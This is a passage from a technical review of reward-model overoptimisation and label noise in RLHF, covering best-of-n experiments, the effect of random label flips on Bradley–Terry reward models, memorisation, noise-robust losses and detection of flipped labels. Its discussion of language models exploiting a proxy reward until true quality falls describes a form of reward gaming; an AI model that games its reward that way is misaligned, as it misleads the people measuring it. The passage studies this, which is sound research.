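| Best-of-n decline without flips | yes | no | in some proxies |

AlpacaFarm had the fewest training pairs, which makes the contrast harder to explain, because less data should make overoptimisation worse. The other differences could all help to hide overoptimisation.

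AlpacaFarm's best-of-n runs stopped at 1,024 draws, where d is 2.44. If its curves follow the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted, any curve that peaks beyond that distance would show only its rising part. With label flips, the peak came at around 16 draws, where d is 1.35, so the flips may have moved the peak from beyond 1,024 draws into the tested range. Coste and colleagues also used noisy labels to illustrate best-of-n overoptimisation, because they found it hard to observe on clean labels with the number of draws they could run.

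AlpacaFarm's proxy was also more than twice as large as the largest in the OpenAI experiments, where larger proxies peaked later. The evaluator may matter too, because a terrible response lowers an average score more than a slightly worse one does, while a win rate counts either as one loss. If hard optimisation produces a few terrible responses among many good ones, the average can fall while the win rate holds steady.

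Differences between individual proxies can hide a decline too. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same clean labels with different random seeds. Some overoptimised under best-of-n, but the one with the highest loss on held-out pairs did not, so an experiment with a single proxy could have either shown overoptimisation or missed it.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes as labels. The judge then labelled about 22,000 other pairs to train proxies of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with no labels flipped to add noise. The proxies are generative reward models, which write out which story is better instead of scoring each one.

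A proxy's accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs is a poor guide to how well it withstands optimisation. Proxies that reason before their verdict were more accurate on such pairs, at every size, than proxies that give their verdict straight away. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the language model trained against the reasoning proxy reached a lower peak gold rating. Runs with reasoning proxies also lost an average of 130 points from peak to finish, against 60 for runs with the other proxies. In one run with a reasoning proxy, the language model reached a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, this means the gold judge would prefer the earlier version's stories about 85% of the time. With a non-reasoning proxy of the same size, the language model peaked at 961.

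Overoptimisation can occur without label noise, and has done so in several set-ups, with both best-of-n and training, including experiments that used an AlpacaFarm reward model as the gold model. Flipping labels also made it appear within 1,024 draws in AlpacaFarm.

It is still unclear why AlpacaFarm's clean labels showed no decline, because none of these researchers varied the range, the proxy size and the evaluator one at a time in that set-up. The short range seems the best explanation, since Coste and colleagues blamed the same limit. The flips may have had such a large effect because the dataset was small. For close pairs, a label with a 25% chance of being flipped carries about a quarter as much information as a clean one. AlpacaFarm's 10,000 noisy labels would then carry about as much information as 2,500 clean ones, not far above the number at which the OpenAI proxies were close to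 guessing.

### More comparisons and a larger gold model

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed a simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data, which Gao and colleagues hadn't found. They tested it with much larger models than Gao and colleagues used. Their gold model is a Llama reward model with 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts that people had typed into the chatbot comparison site LMArena, drew 600 responses to each and formed 300 pairs per prompt. By adding prompts, they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. They looked for the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 draws.

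The rule that the peak gold score grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, comes from a simplified model. In this model, the responses' gold scores are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ, so the best of m responses scores at most about σ√(2 log m) above average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and only some share p of these will suit a given prompt. Because the comparisons give no information about any other response, no method can gain more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) from them. Separately, a trained model with KL divergence K from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K). The lower of the two limits applies.

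Under the second limit, the gain can grow at most in proportion to √K, the distance d, which matches the early rise that Gao and colleagues observed. The first limit implies that a KL divergence much beyond log(pM) is wasted. But these limits don't explain why gold scores fall. Aouad and colleagues construct an ideal proxy that makes the best possible use of the comparisons, and optimising harder against it eventually stops helping but never does harm. The decline must therefore come from the ways real proxies fall short of that ideal.

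The √(log M) rule fits well, accounting for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score for the smallest proxy, compared with 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. Growth in proportion to log M accounts for 99.0%, and the difference from the √(log M) rule is not statistically significant. With clean labels, √(log M) fits the two larger proxies better than log M does. Under both rules, returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55.

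A good fit doesn't mean the simplified model is correct. Real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones, but the simplified model assumes independent scores and allows for generalisation only crudely, through the share p. The gold scores were also skewed towards low values, rather than normally distributed, on all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined closely.

They also tested noisy labels, which brought a rater gap back into the design. They drew each winner at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of always choosing the response with the higher gold score. Of the 300,000 labels, 33.6% differed from the noiseless ones. This rate is higher than AlpacaFarm's 25%, but the errors fall mainly on pairs with close gold scores. If all pairs had the same gap in gold score, a rate of 33.6% would correspond to a gap of just 0.68.

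The rule still held with these noisy labels, though the fit was slightly looser. It accounted for 95.1% of the variation with the smallest proxy and 96.3% with the middle one. Aouad and colleagues didn't run the largest on noisy labels. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted marginally better than its square root. The researchers suspect that more comparisons are needed to average out the noise. These percentages describe only the shape of the growth. They don't measure how much the wrong labels reduced quality, because noise could lower the peak at every value of M without worsening the fit.

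## What random label flips do to a reward model

Random flips give every pair the same chance of a wrong label, so their average effect on a reward model is easy to calculate if the model has unlimited data. With limited data, the model can also memorise individual flipped labels, which harms it in a different way.

### A ceiling on score differences

Suppose the truth prefers A to B with probability p, and the simulation flips each label with probability ε. The label can favour A because the truth did and no flip occurred, or because the truth favoured B and a flip did occur:

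P(label is A) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Flipping each label at random with probability ε changes the probability that a response is labelled as preferred from p to ε + (1 − 2ε)p. At ε = 25%, this is the AlpacaFarm formula, 0.25 + 0.5p. Flips multiply the probability's distance from one half by 1 − 2ε, so the response more likely to be preferred stays the same as long as ε is below one half.

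A Bradley–Terry reward model fits the difference between two responses' scores to the log-odds of the labels, ln[P/(1 − P)], where P is the probability that response A is labeled better than B. If a fraction ε of labels is flipped at random, P is only 1 − ε even when A is always better, so the log-odds can't exceed ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is about 1.1 at a flip rate of 25%. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, trained a reward model on a very large number of noisy labels for a single pair. Its predicted probability for the better response settled near 80% with 20% flips and near 60% with 40% flips, as the formula implies.

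Large leads shrink more than small ones. At 25% flips, a true lead of 1 becomes 0.47, a lead of 3 becomes 0.98 and a lead of 6 becomes 1.09. This weakens reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If A and B start out equally likely and β = 1, a lead of 3 would give A 95% of the probability, while a lead of 0.98 gives it only 73%. A smaller β would compensate, but no single value corrects both small and large leads.

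Flips can change the order of two responses that are never compared directly. Take four responses with true scores W = 5, X = 4, Y = 2 and Z = 0, and suppose the labels cover only the pairs W and Z, X and Y, and Y and Z. At 25% flips, W's lead over Z shrinks from 5 to 1.08. X's lead over Y and Y's lead over Z each shrink from 2 to 0.80, which puts X 1.60 ahead of Z. The reward model now ranks X above W, although it still ranks every compared pair correctly, and more labels for these three pairs would not correct this. Real datasets have many more links between responses, so such reversals are probably less common there.

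### The cost in labels

Flipping each label with probability ε multiplies its signal by 1 − 2ε, while labels on close pairs remain about as variable as before. The error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so recovering the original precision takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels.

| Flip rate | Largest possible log-odds | Labels needed, relative to clean ones | Bits per label if the truth is deterministic |
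|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.6 times | 0.53 |
| 25% | 1.10 | 4 times | 0.19 |
| 35% | 0.62 | 11 times | 0.07 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 25 times | 0.03 |

The last column applies when one response in each pair is better and the two are equally likely to be the better one. A clean label then carries one bit of information, and a label flipped with probability ε carries 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) bits.

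*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² for a version of DPO that corrects for flips. The proof assumes that the developer knows the flip rate, that flips are independent of the pair, that the model is linear in a fixed set of features, and that the starting model's responses cover all of those features. It also compares two upper bounds on the shortfall in quality, so the factor is only an approximate guide to the effect of flips.

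The factor of 4 is too low for measuring large leads. With 25% of labels flipped, estimating a lead of 3 takes about 18 times as many labels as it would with no flips, because clean labels on such a pair hardly vary and the flips add a lot of variance.

### Errors on easy pairs and on close ones

When a simulator draws each winner from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, the worse response wins with probability 1/(1 + e^gap), where gap is the difference between the two gold scores. Label errors are therefore most common in pairs with similar scores. If half of a dataset's pairs have a gap of 4 and the other half a gap of 0.072, the worse response wins in about 2% of the first half and 48% of the second.

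| | Uniform flips | Bradley–Terry sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on easy pairs (gap 4) | 25% | 1.8% |
| Wrong labels on close pairs (gap 0.072) | 25% | 48.2% |
| Wrong labels overall | 25% | 25% |
| Average gold score lost by choosing the labelled winner | 0.51 | 0.05 |

The error rates are equal, but the uniform flips reduce quality nearly ten times as much. Sampled labels don't distort the scores, because the reward model's loss assumes this kind of randomness. How often the worse response wins also helps the model learn how much worse it is. Aouad and colleagues found that their rule for the peak still held with 33.6% sampled errors, but this is therefore weak evidence about uniform flips at the same rate.

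A simulator can also use both kinds of noise. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) simulates preferences between short stretches of an agent's behaviour. It draws each label from a Bradley–Terry probability and then flips it with a fixed probability, so the formula for P(label is A) still applies, with p as the Bradley–Terry probability. It also discards pairs in which both options are poor, and it records very close pairs as ties.

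### An experiment with swapped labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested uniform flips on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. Wu swapped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels on 160,800 training pairs and trained each reward model for one pass over the data. The models were DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Wu tested both on 8,552 pairs with unswapped labels.

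In the curves Wu fitted to the results, the average margin halved at a swap rate of about 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the labelled winner gets the higher score, fell more slowly.

| Labels swapped | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) | Correlation between score and length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
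| 30% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.15 |

Random flips should reduce the margin more than the accuracy, because they shrink the reward gap between two responses but mostly preserve which one scores higher, and accuracy depends only on which one scores higher. Wu describes accuracy as "virtually unchanged", which is too strong. The model trained on unswapped labels was only about 17 points better than guessing, so a drop of 4.5 points removes about a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

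The halving points fit the theory less well. If a model fits the label probabilities perfectly, its average margin should halve at a flip rate of 25% or earlier, because that rate halves small margins and shrinks large ones by more. DeBERTa's did, but Gemma's didn't. Wu suggests that larger models tolerate more noise. One epoch may also have been too short for Gemma's margins to reach their full size on clean labels, which would make the decline from flipped labels look smaller.

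HH-RLHF already contained wrong labels. Wu puts the share at 10% to 15%, citing 63% agreement between researchers and the dataset's annotators. That estimate seems low, because if both groups err independently and equally often, 63% agreement implies an error rate of nearly 25%.

The growing link between score and length is a systematic bias, even though the flips were random. Length is a simple feature that differs in almost every pair, so a model can still learn to reward it when the labels are too noisy for it to learn subtler features. At 50% swaps, the ordinary correlation fell because the scores had bunched near zero, but the rank correlation, which ignores the size of the differences, was 0.39. A model can't learn to prefer length from completely random labels, so this ordering must have another source, perhaps the pretrained network.

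Wu then used the reward models for best-of-n selection on 200 prompts, with up to 64 draws per prompt, and scored the selected responses with a gold reward model trained on unswapped labels. The gain in gold score fell from 0.335 with the clean proxy to roughly zero at 50% swaps. The clean proxy had an advantage because it and the gold model were trained on the same labels. The score each proxy gave its selected responses rose with the number of draws, even at 50% swaps. This would happen with any scorer, because the highest of 64 scores is almost always higher than the highest of two, though Wu calls it an illusion of optimisation.

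In a further test, Wu reversed either the 30% of pairs with the highest margins or the 30% with the lowest. Reversing the low-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the high-margin pairs left most of it intact. This is compatible with the calculation above, in which errors on close pairs did little harm, because Bradley–Terry sampling reverses only about half of the closest pairs, which leaves their labels uninformative. Wu reversed all of them, which makes their labels consistently wrong. The test is therefore evidence about systematic errors, not sampling noise.

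### When models memorise the flips

The calculations so far assume that a model can't memorize the label of an individual pair. This is roughly true in a single epoch over a large dataset. Flipped and correct labels on similar pairs push the weights in opposite directions, and the correct labels have the larger total effect because there are more of them. In later epochs the model trains on pairs it has already seen, and if it is large enough it can reduce its loss by memorizing each pair's label, right or wrong.

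In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) measured how often reward models match flipped labels they were trained on, using summaries of Reddit posts. They swapped 25% of the training labels and trained small reward models for 10,000 steps, or roughly ten epochs. The models were about 77% accurate on new pairs from the same source, so a model that had learned only general patterns would match about 23% of the swapped labels. These models matched nearly half. In other runs, the share ranged from about a third to more than half.

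Averaging the predictions of two such models didn't remove the memorised labels, but averaging their weights removed some of them. Ramé and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which each training run learns some features and misses others. If one run in ten learns a feature, the feature keeps a tenth of its influence when many models' predictions are averaged, and only a hundredth when their weights are averaged. Features that every run learns keep their full influence under both methods. Memorised labels tend to depend on quirks of a single run, so weight averaging suppresses them more than prediction averaging does.

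The evidence on how many epochs are safe is mixed. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse" in reward-model performance in a second epoch over the same data. *Beyond Binary Preferences* trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model for five epochs and found much less damage. Its score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 0.804 with 25% of the labels corrupted and 0.757 with 50%, and the damage became severe only when all the labels were corrupted. But the corrupted labels were assigned at random rather than reversed, so some were right by chance. With only two possible labels, randomising 50% would reverse just 25%.

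*PaTaRM* (2025) reports that a Bradley–Terry reward model got steadily worse as random flips increased and eventually did no better than chance. It attributes the collapse to contradictory labels. At flip rates below 50%, most labels are still correct, so contradiction alone can't be the reason, and too little data or memorisation must also contribute.

The expected loss in ordinary training includes a term for fitting wrong labels, and Pan and colleagues argue that this term forces a model to memorise noise. The term does pull predictions towards the wrong labels, which is why the log-odds have a ceiling, but memorisation is a separate effect that requires a model that can tell individual items apart.

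To find out which pairs models memorise, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained a reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of the data and compared its predictions for each pair with and without that pair in training. Training on a pair helped most when the rater had expressed a strong preference, so much of the memorisation was of easy pairs. The models also learned which chatbots people usually liked and memorised the cases in which a popular chatbot lost. Verhoeven and colleagues didn't flip any labels, but a flipped label on an easy pair is a similar exception to a general pattern.

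### Losses that correct for flips

Developers who know the flip rate can build it into the training loss. Let m be the margin and L(m) = −log σ(m) the ordinary loss. The last column assumes that A is always better and that 25% of labels are flipped. It gives the probability that a model trained on each loss with unlimited data would assign to A.

| Loss | Formula | Fitted probability of A |
|---|---|---|
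| Ordinary | L(m) | 75% |
| Label smoothing | (1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m) | 62.5% |
| Robust DPO's correction | [(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)]/(1 − 2ε) | 100% |
| Exact likelihood | −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)] | 100% |

Label smoothing shrinks the leads a second time, though it also reduces how much memorisation can lower the loss. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues object that the exact likelihood is biased too, because its average over the flips doesn't equal the clean loss. But the scores that minimise it are still correct. Wang and colleagues' new "unbiased" loss is the exact likelihood plus a constant, so training is identical with either.

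Robust DPO's correction and the exact likelihood both recover the right probability, but they respond very differently to a label that contradicts the model. At a margin of −5 and a flip rate of 25%, the ordinary loss pushes the model towards the label with a weight of 0.99. Robust DPO's correction uses a weight of 1.49 and relies on the more numerous correct labels to cancel the harm from flipped ones. It also keeps pushing with a weight of at least 0.5 on labels the model already fits, so a model that can memorise never converges. The exact likelihood uses a weight of only 0.01, which limits the harm from flipped labels but means that correct labels would do little to fix a confident mistake.

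Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating the flip rate does no harm with their loss, assuming that one response in each pair is always better. If people really prefer A 80% of the time and the developer assumes 25% flips, the loss treats every vote for B as noise and increases A's reward lead over B without limit.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested their correction on a simple task, writing positive film reviews. They flipped 40% of the labels and used a sentiment classifier as the gold model. Reinforcement learning reached an average gold score of 0.78 with an ordinary reward model, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with their correction. With clean labels, it reached 0.99.

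The older corrections helped much less in Wang and colleagues' experiments with chatbot replies and summaries. In these experiments, Llama-3.2-3B reward models picked the best of 20 responses, with GPT-5 as judge. Averaged over flip rates of 0%, 20% and 40%, the win rate against the starting model was 75.5% with the ordinary loss, 75.7% with either older correction and 79.4% with the exact likelihood. Picking the best response depends only on the order of the scores, so a correction that mostly rescales them can't help much. The exact likelihood probably did better because it gives little weight to labels that contradict the reward model.

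Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) support this explanation with simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a linear model on labels with random flips and compared its weights with the true ones. Robust DPO's correction reduced the relative error from 0.63 to 0.41 but left the angle between the estimated and true weights unchanged, so it corrected the size of the scores without changing which responses scored higher.

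Newer methods adjust each pair separately. PLC-DPO uses the current margin to estimate whether a label is correct, flipped or a tie, and mixes three losses accordingly. RW-DPO, from Luo and colleagues, reduces the weight of labels that conflict with the model's predictions. Luo and colleagues compared both methods with older ones by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter language model for two epochs on about 20,000 pairs. The table gives win rates against ordinary DPO trained on unflipped labels.

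| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Both newer methods also beat ordinary DPO when Luo and colleagues flipped no labels, with win rates of 53.8% and 52.8%, so part of their advantage does not come from handling the added flips. PLC-DPO also corrected flipped and unflipped pairs about equally, so a method can withstand random flips without identifying which pairs were flipped.

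## Finding flipped labels from a reward model's uncertainty

To choose which labels raters should recheck, a developer needs a score for each pair that tends to be higher when the label is wrong. Several candidate scores can be computed from a reward model, and papers call most of them uncertainty. But they measure different things, and some have little to do with whether the label is wrong.

### What the signals measure

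The simplest signal is the margin, which is negative when the reward model scores the rejected response above the chosen one. Ranking pairs by training loss gives the same order, because the loss rises whenever the margin falls.

Margins vary from one training run to another, so researchers often train several reward models and average their margins. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the ten margins for every pair. Like ensemble variance, the standard deviation measures disagreement between the models, but it uses the margin for a pair instead of the score for a single response, so adding a constant to one model's scores doesn't change it.

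Three of their examples illustrate how far these signals can diverge.

| Prompt | Mean margin | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | −5.86 | 0.75 |
| Help with an outdoor running routine | 0.003 | 0.22 |
| A singer's home address | 9.16 | 0.99 |

The label for the singer's address pair is reasonable, since it ranks a refusal above a reply that gives an address. Yet this pair has the largest standard deviation of the three, so ranking pairs by disagreement between models would put it first for review. Ranking by low confidence, meaning predicted probabilities near 50%, would put the running routine first, where both replies are short questions about what the user wants and the label hardly matters. Only ranking by negative margins would put the study advice first, which Wang and colleagues give as their example of an incorrect label. The models show little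 uncertainty about that pair, with a mean margin nearly eight standard deviations below zero.

When Wang and colleagues sorted the training pairs into 20 groups by mean margin, the standard deviation across models was highest in the groups at both ends. They suggest that models tend to disagree about both strong preferences and serious errors. Differences in scale between the models may be enough to explain this. If one model's scores are spread 10% more widely than another's, their margins differ by about 0.9 on a pair with a margin of 9 and hardly at all on a pair with a margin near zero. Either way, the best labels are as likely as the worst to have a large standard deviation.

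*RewardUQ* gives each response's score r confidence bounds of r ± βu, where u is the estimated uncertainty of the score and β sets the width. Suppose B is labeled the better response in the Great Fire pair, but the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. If βu is 0.3, the intervals run from 1.2 to 1.8 for A and from 0.2 to 0.8 for B. They don't overlap, so the reward model confidently ranks A above B, contrary to the label. If βu is 0.6, the intervals overlap, and a cautious detector would not flag the label.

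*RewardUQ* compared four ways of estimating u: an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model, an ensemble of lightweight adapters that modify the whole model, repeated passes with random parts of the network switched off, and a Bayesian output layer that computes u from a formula. The scoring rewarded confidence in correct predictions and penalised it in mistakes. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings but did worse than the small networks when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model mattered more. Methods with a frozen language model improved greatly when that model had already been trained as a reward model. Gains diminished with model size, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in larger models. Overconfidence is a particular problem when checking labels, because a confident mistake by the reward model looks like a wrong label.

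Researchers originally wanted these estimates for other purposes, such as reducing the cost of collecting preferences. *RewardUQ* cites a 2022 paper by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, among the work that used uncertainty this way and trained each ensemble member on resampled data. The best pair to label next is one for which the model's uncertainty is high, but a flipped label may well be on a pair for which it is very low.

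### The probability that a label is wrong

A margin becomes more useful when combined with the flip rate. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each label is to be correct. Let p be the model's probability that the truth favours the labelled winner. Then

P(label is wrong) = ε(1 − p) / [ε(1 − p) + (1 − ε)p].

The log-odds that a label is right are its margin plus ln((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 25%, the second term is 1.10, so a label is more likely wrong than right only if its margin is below −1.10. The Great Fire label has a margin of −1 and a 48% chance of being wrong; if its margin were −3, the chance would be 87%.

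The formula requires margins that reflect true preferences, but ordinary training on flipped labels shrinks them. With unlimited data and 25% flips, score differences can't exceed 1.10, so the formula would never rate a label as more likely wrong than right if those margins were used directly. Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by alternating between calculating each label's chance of being right and training the language model with those chances as weights, while updating the estimated flip rate. With a single rater, this amounts to maximising the exact likelihood from the previous section, with ε learned from the data.

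Margins also shrink in experiments. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) flipped labels in UltraFeedback and measured the calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often its predictions are right. The error fell from 0.183 without flips to 0.086 with 30% flips. The reward models had been overconfident, and the noise probably reduced this by pulling their predictions towards 50%. Large negative margins would also have become rarer, so a fixed cut-off that works at one flip rate may flag almost nothing at another.

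### What contradiction can reveal

A simple detector flags every label that the reward model contradicts. Let a be the model's accuracy, the probability that it gives the higher score to the truly better response. A flipped label names the worse response, so the model contradicts it whenever the model is right, with probability a. A correct label gets a flag only when the model is wrong, with probability 1 − a. The detector's recall, the share of flipped labels it finds, is therefore a. Its precision, the share of flagged labels that are really wrong, is

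precision = εa / [εa + (1 − ε)(1 − a)].

With 10,000 pairs, 25% of them flipped, and 75% accuracy, the detector finds 1,875 of the 2,500 flipped labels and wrongly flags 1,875 of the 7,500 correct ones, so half the flags are false.

| Reward model's accuracy | Recall | Precision at 10% flips | Precision at 25% flips | Precision at 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 17% | 38% | 55% |
| 75% | 75% | 25% | 50% | 67% |
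| 90% | 90% | 50% | 75% | 86% |

Precision exceeds one half only when the reward model's accuracy, a, is higher than the accuracy of the labels, 1 − ε, so a dataset with fewer flipped labels requires a more accurate reward model.

It is hard to tell which row applies to real data. Wu's reward model matched about 67% of the HH-RLHF test labels before any swaps, but some of those labels are wrong. If the label errors are independent of the model's errors, the model's true accuracy is about 71% if 10% of the labels are wrong and 84% if 25% are.

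The formula assumes that the reward model's mistakes are independent of the flips. Random flips don't depend on the pair, so they satisfy this as long as the model didn't train on the pairs it scores. A model that did can memorise the flipped labels and fail to flag them, and if it memorises every label, it flags nothing. In Ramé and colleagues' experiment, memorisation would have cut recall on the training pairs from about 77% to little more than 50%. Precision may not fall, because the model also learns the correct labels and so raises fewer false flags.

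Averaging ten models doesn't solve the problem if all ten trained on the same wrong label. One remedy is to split the data into five parts and score each part with a model trained on the other four. Another is to score each pair just before the model first trains on it. A third is to use reward models trained on other data.

A detector can trade recall for precision by flagging a label only when the reward model prefers the other response by a wide margin. If the model is right on 95% of wide-margin pairs and 25% of labels are flipped, the flags have a precision of 86%, but the detector misses every flip on a close pair.

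Some flips are undetectable even with perfect knowledge of the scores. Luo and colleagues study the case where the simulator draws the true label from the Bradley–Terry probabilities before any flip, so the weaker response sometimes wins without a flip. If a flip and no flip are equally likely, the best possible detector errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the gap between the true scores. That is 27% at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 3. Identifying every flip among n pairs without a mistake requires gaps of at least about ln n, which is 9.2 for 10,000 pairs. If a gold model always picks its higher-scoring response, knowing the gold scores reveals every flip, so detection rates from the two kinds of simulator aren't comparable.

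The limit applies when each pair has only one label, and collecting more labels per pair can overcome it. If three raters each err independently 25% of the time, their majority is wrong 16% of the time, and with five raters the figure falls to 10%. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often each rater confuses a win, a loss and a tie, and infers the true preference from all the votes together, without using a reward model's uncertainty. The method assumes that raters' mistakes are independent given the true preference, which doesn't hold when raters tend to make the same mistakes.

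### Removing or reversing the flagged labels

A developer who can't have the flagged pairs reviewed can either reverse their labels or remove them. Reversing every flagged label makes all the labels match the reward model's choices, so their accuracy becomes the model's accuracy, a. This is an improvement only if a is above 1 − ε, which is also the condition for the flags' precision to be above one half. Removing the flagged pairs keeps only the labels on which the rater and the model agree. If 25% of labels are flipped and the model is 75% accurate, 90% of the remaining labels are correct, but 37.5% of the data is lost.

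A rough way to compare the two is to count a label with error rate e as about (1 − 2e)² clean labels. The table does this for 10,000 pairs with 25% flips.

| Reward model's accuracy | No cleaning | Flagged labels reversed | Flagged pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 2,500 | 900 | 2,800 |
| 75% | 2,500 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 6,400 | 6,000 |

Reversing flagged labels becomes better than removing them only when accuracy reaches about 88%, where precision is 71%. When precision is between 50% and 71%, removing them is still better, even though most of the flags are correct.

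These figures overstate how well both treatments work, because they are calculated as if the remaining errors were random. After cleaning, every remaining error is on a pair that the reward model also gets wrong. A new model trained on the cleaned labels will learn the old model's mistakes, with no labels left to contradict them. *PLC-DPO* discusses a version of this danger, which it calls self-confirmation, where an early mistake by the model can lead to wrong corrections that reinforce the mistake. Its method therefore trains normally at first and phases the corrections in.

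### Tests on known flips

Few researchers inject known flips and report how many a detector finds. Most judge a method only by the quality of the model it trains. *When Human Preferences Flip* does compare predicted flip probabilities with the actual flips. For flips that depend on features such as length, it reports a clear separation between flipped and unflipped labels.

Cao and colleagues tested a related quantity, an estimate of the labels' overall reliability. They treated GPT-4o's labels on UltraFeedback pairs as the truth, added noise at known rates, and trained a small model with their method. The resulting estimate closely followed the true value, both for one simulated annotator and for two with different noise rates.

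Estimating the flip rate is much easier than finding the flips. A reward model with 75% accuracy contradicts 25% of the labels when none are flipped and 35% when a fifth are. Anyone who knows the accuracy can calculate the flip rate from the share of contradicted labels, but at a flip rate of 20%, only 43% of the contradicted labels are wrong. For individual labels, Cao and colleagues give selected examples. In one, the prompt asks only for a category number. The response labeled as preferred gives the right number and then rambles through unrelated problems, while the rejected response gives the same number and one line of explanation. The method estimates a 3.7% chance that this label is correct, which seems reasonable, but a few good examples don't show how often the method is wrong.

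The method is also more sensitive to its starting reliability estimate than the theory suggests. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value from any starting point if the model is perfectly calibrated. In their experiments with Mistral-7B, however, starting from 90% gave a length-adjusted win rate of 35.5%, while starting from 99%, 75% or 55% gave about 31%.

Luo and colleagues report detection rates directly. In a simulation with a linear model, they flipped only clear-cut pairs, those with a true score gap of at least 3.5, at overall rates of 5% and 10%. In their language-model experiment, they also counted how many of the uniform flips RW-DPO flagged.

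| Method | Setting | Flipped pairs flagged | Unflipped pairs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RW-DPO | simulation, clear-cut flips | 95% | 0.8% | 91% |
| Trimmed logistic regression | simulation, clear-cut flips | 94% | 0.4% | 95% |
| PLC-DPO | simulation, clear-cut flips | 99% | 15% | 35% |
| Mean-shift regression | simulation, clear-cut flips | 99% | 35% | 19% |
| RW-DPO | language model, 10–30% flips | 30–31% | 11–13% | 24–50% |

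The simulation shows that margins can identify flips very well when the flips fall on easy pairs and the model has the right form. Trimmed regression, an older method that discards suspicious comparisons, was slightly more precise than both RW-DPO and PLC-DPO, although Luo and colleagues emphasise RW-DPO's advantage over PLC-DPO.

On the language model, RW-DPO missed more than two thirds of the flips. Its precision was 24% at a flip rate of 10% and 50% at a flip rate of 30%, compared with 10% and 30% for random flagging. By the formula above, a reward model with 75% accuracy and no cut-off would reach 25% and 56% precision, with more than twice the recall. RW-DPO scores pairs that the model has already trained on, so memorised flips may partly explain its weaker results. Luo and colleagues found higher precision after two epochs than after one, which seems to contradict this, but they also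 used a stricter cut-off in the two-epoch runs.

*PLC-DPO* measures detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Guessing gives 0.5. At a flip rate of 20%, the method's AUROC was 0.731, and the weight it gave to the possibility of a flip averaged 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the rest. Simply flagging every label the reward model contradicts gives an AUROC equal to the model's accuracy, so a 73% accurate model would do about as well that way. The paper describes some of its flips as "hard-pair" corruption, and these may be harder to find than uniform flips.

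That result is hard to reconcile with Luo and colleagues' finding that PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. With average weights of 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the rest, about 38% of the total weight should fall on the flipped fifth of the data, but Luo and colleagues found 20%. They used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, while *PLC-DPO* ran its main diagnostic on one with 7 billion, but when the scores were calculated may matter more. *PLC-DPO* accumulated its scores during training, and in a single epoch each score comes before the model has trained on that pair. Luo and colleagues recalculated the weights from the final model after two epochs, when it had seen every flipped label twice.

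### Flags on natural labels

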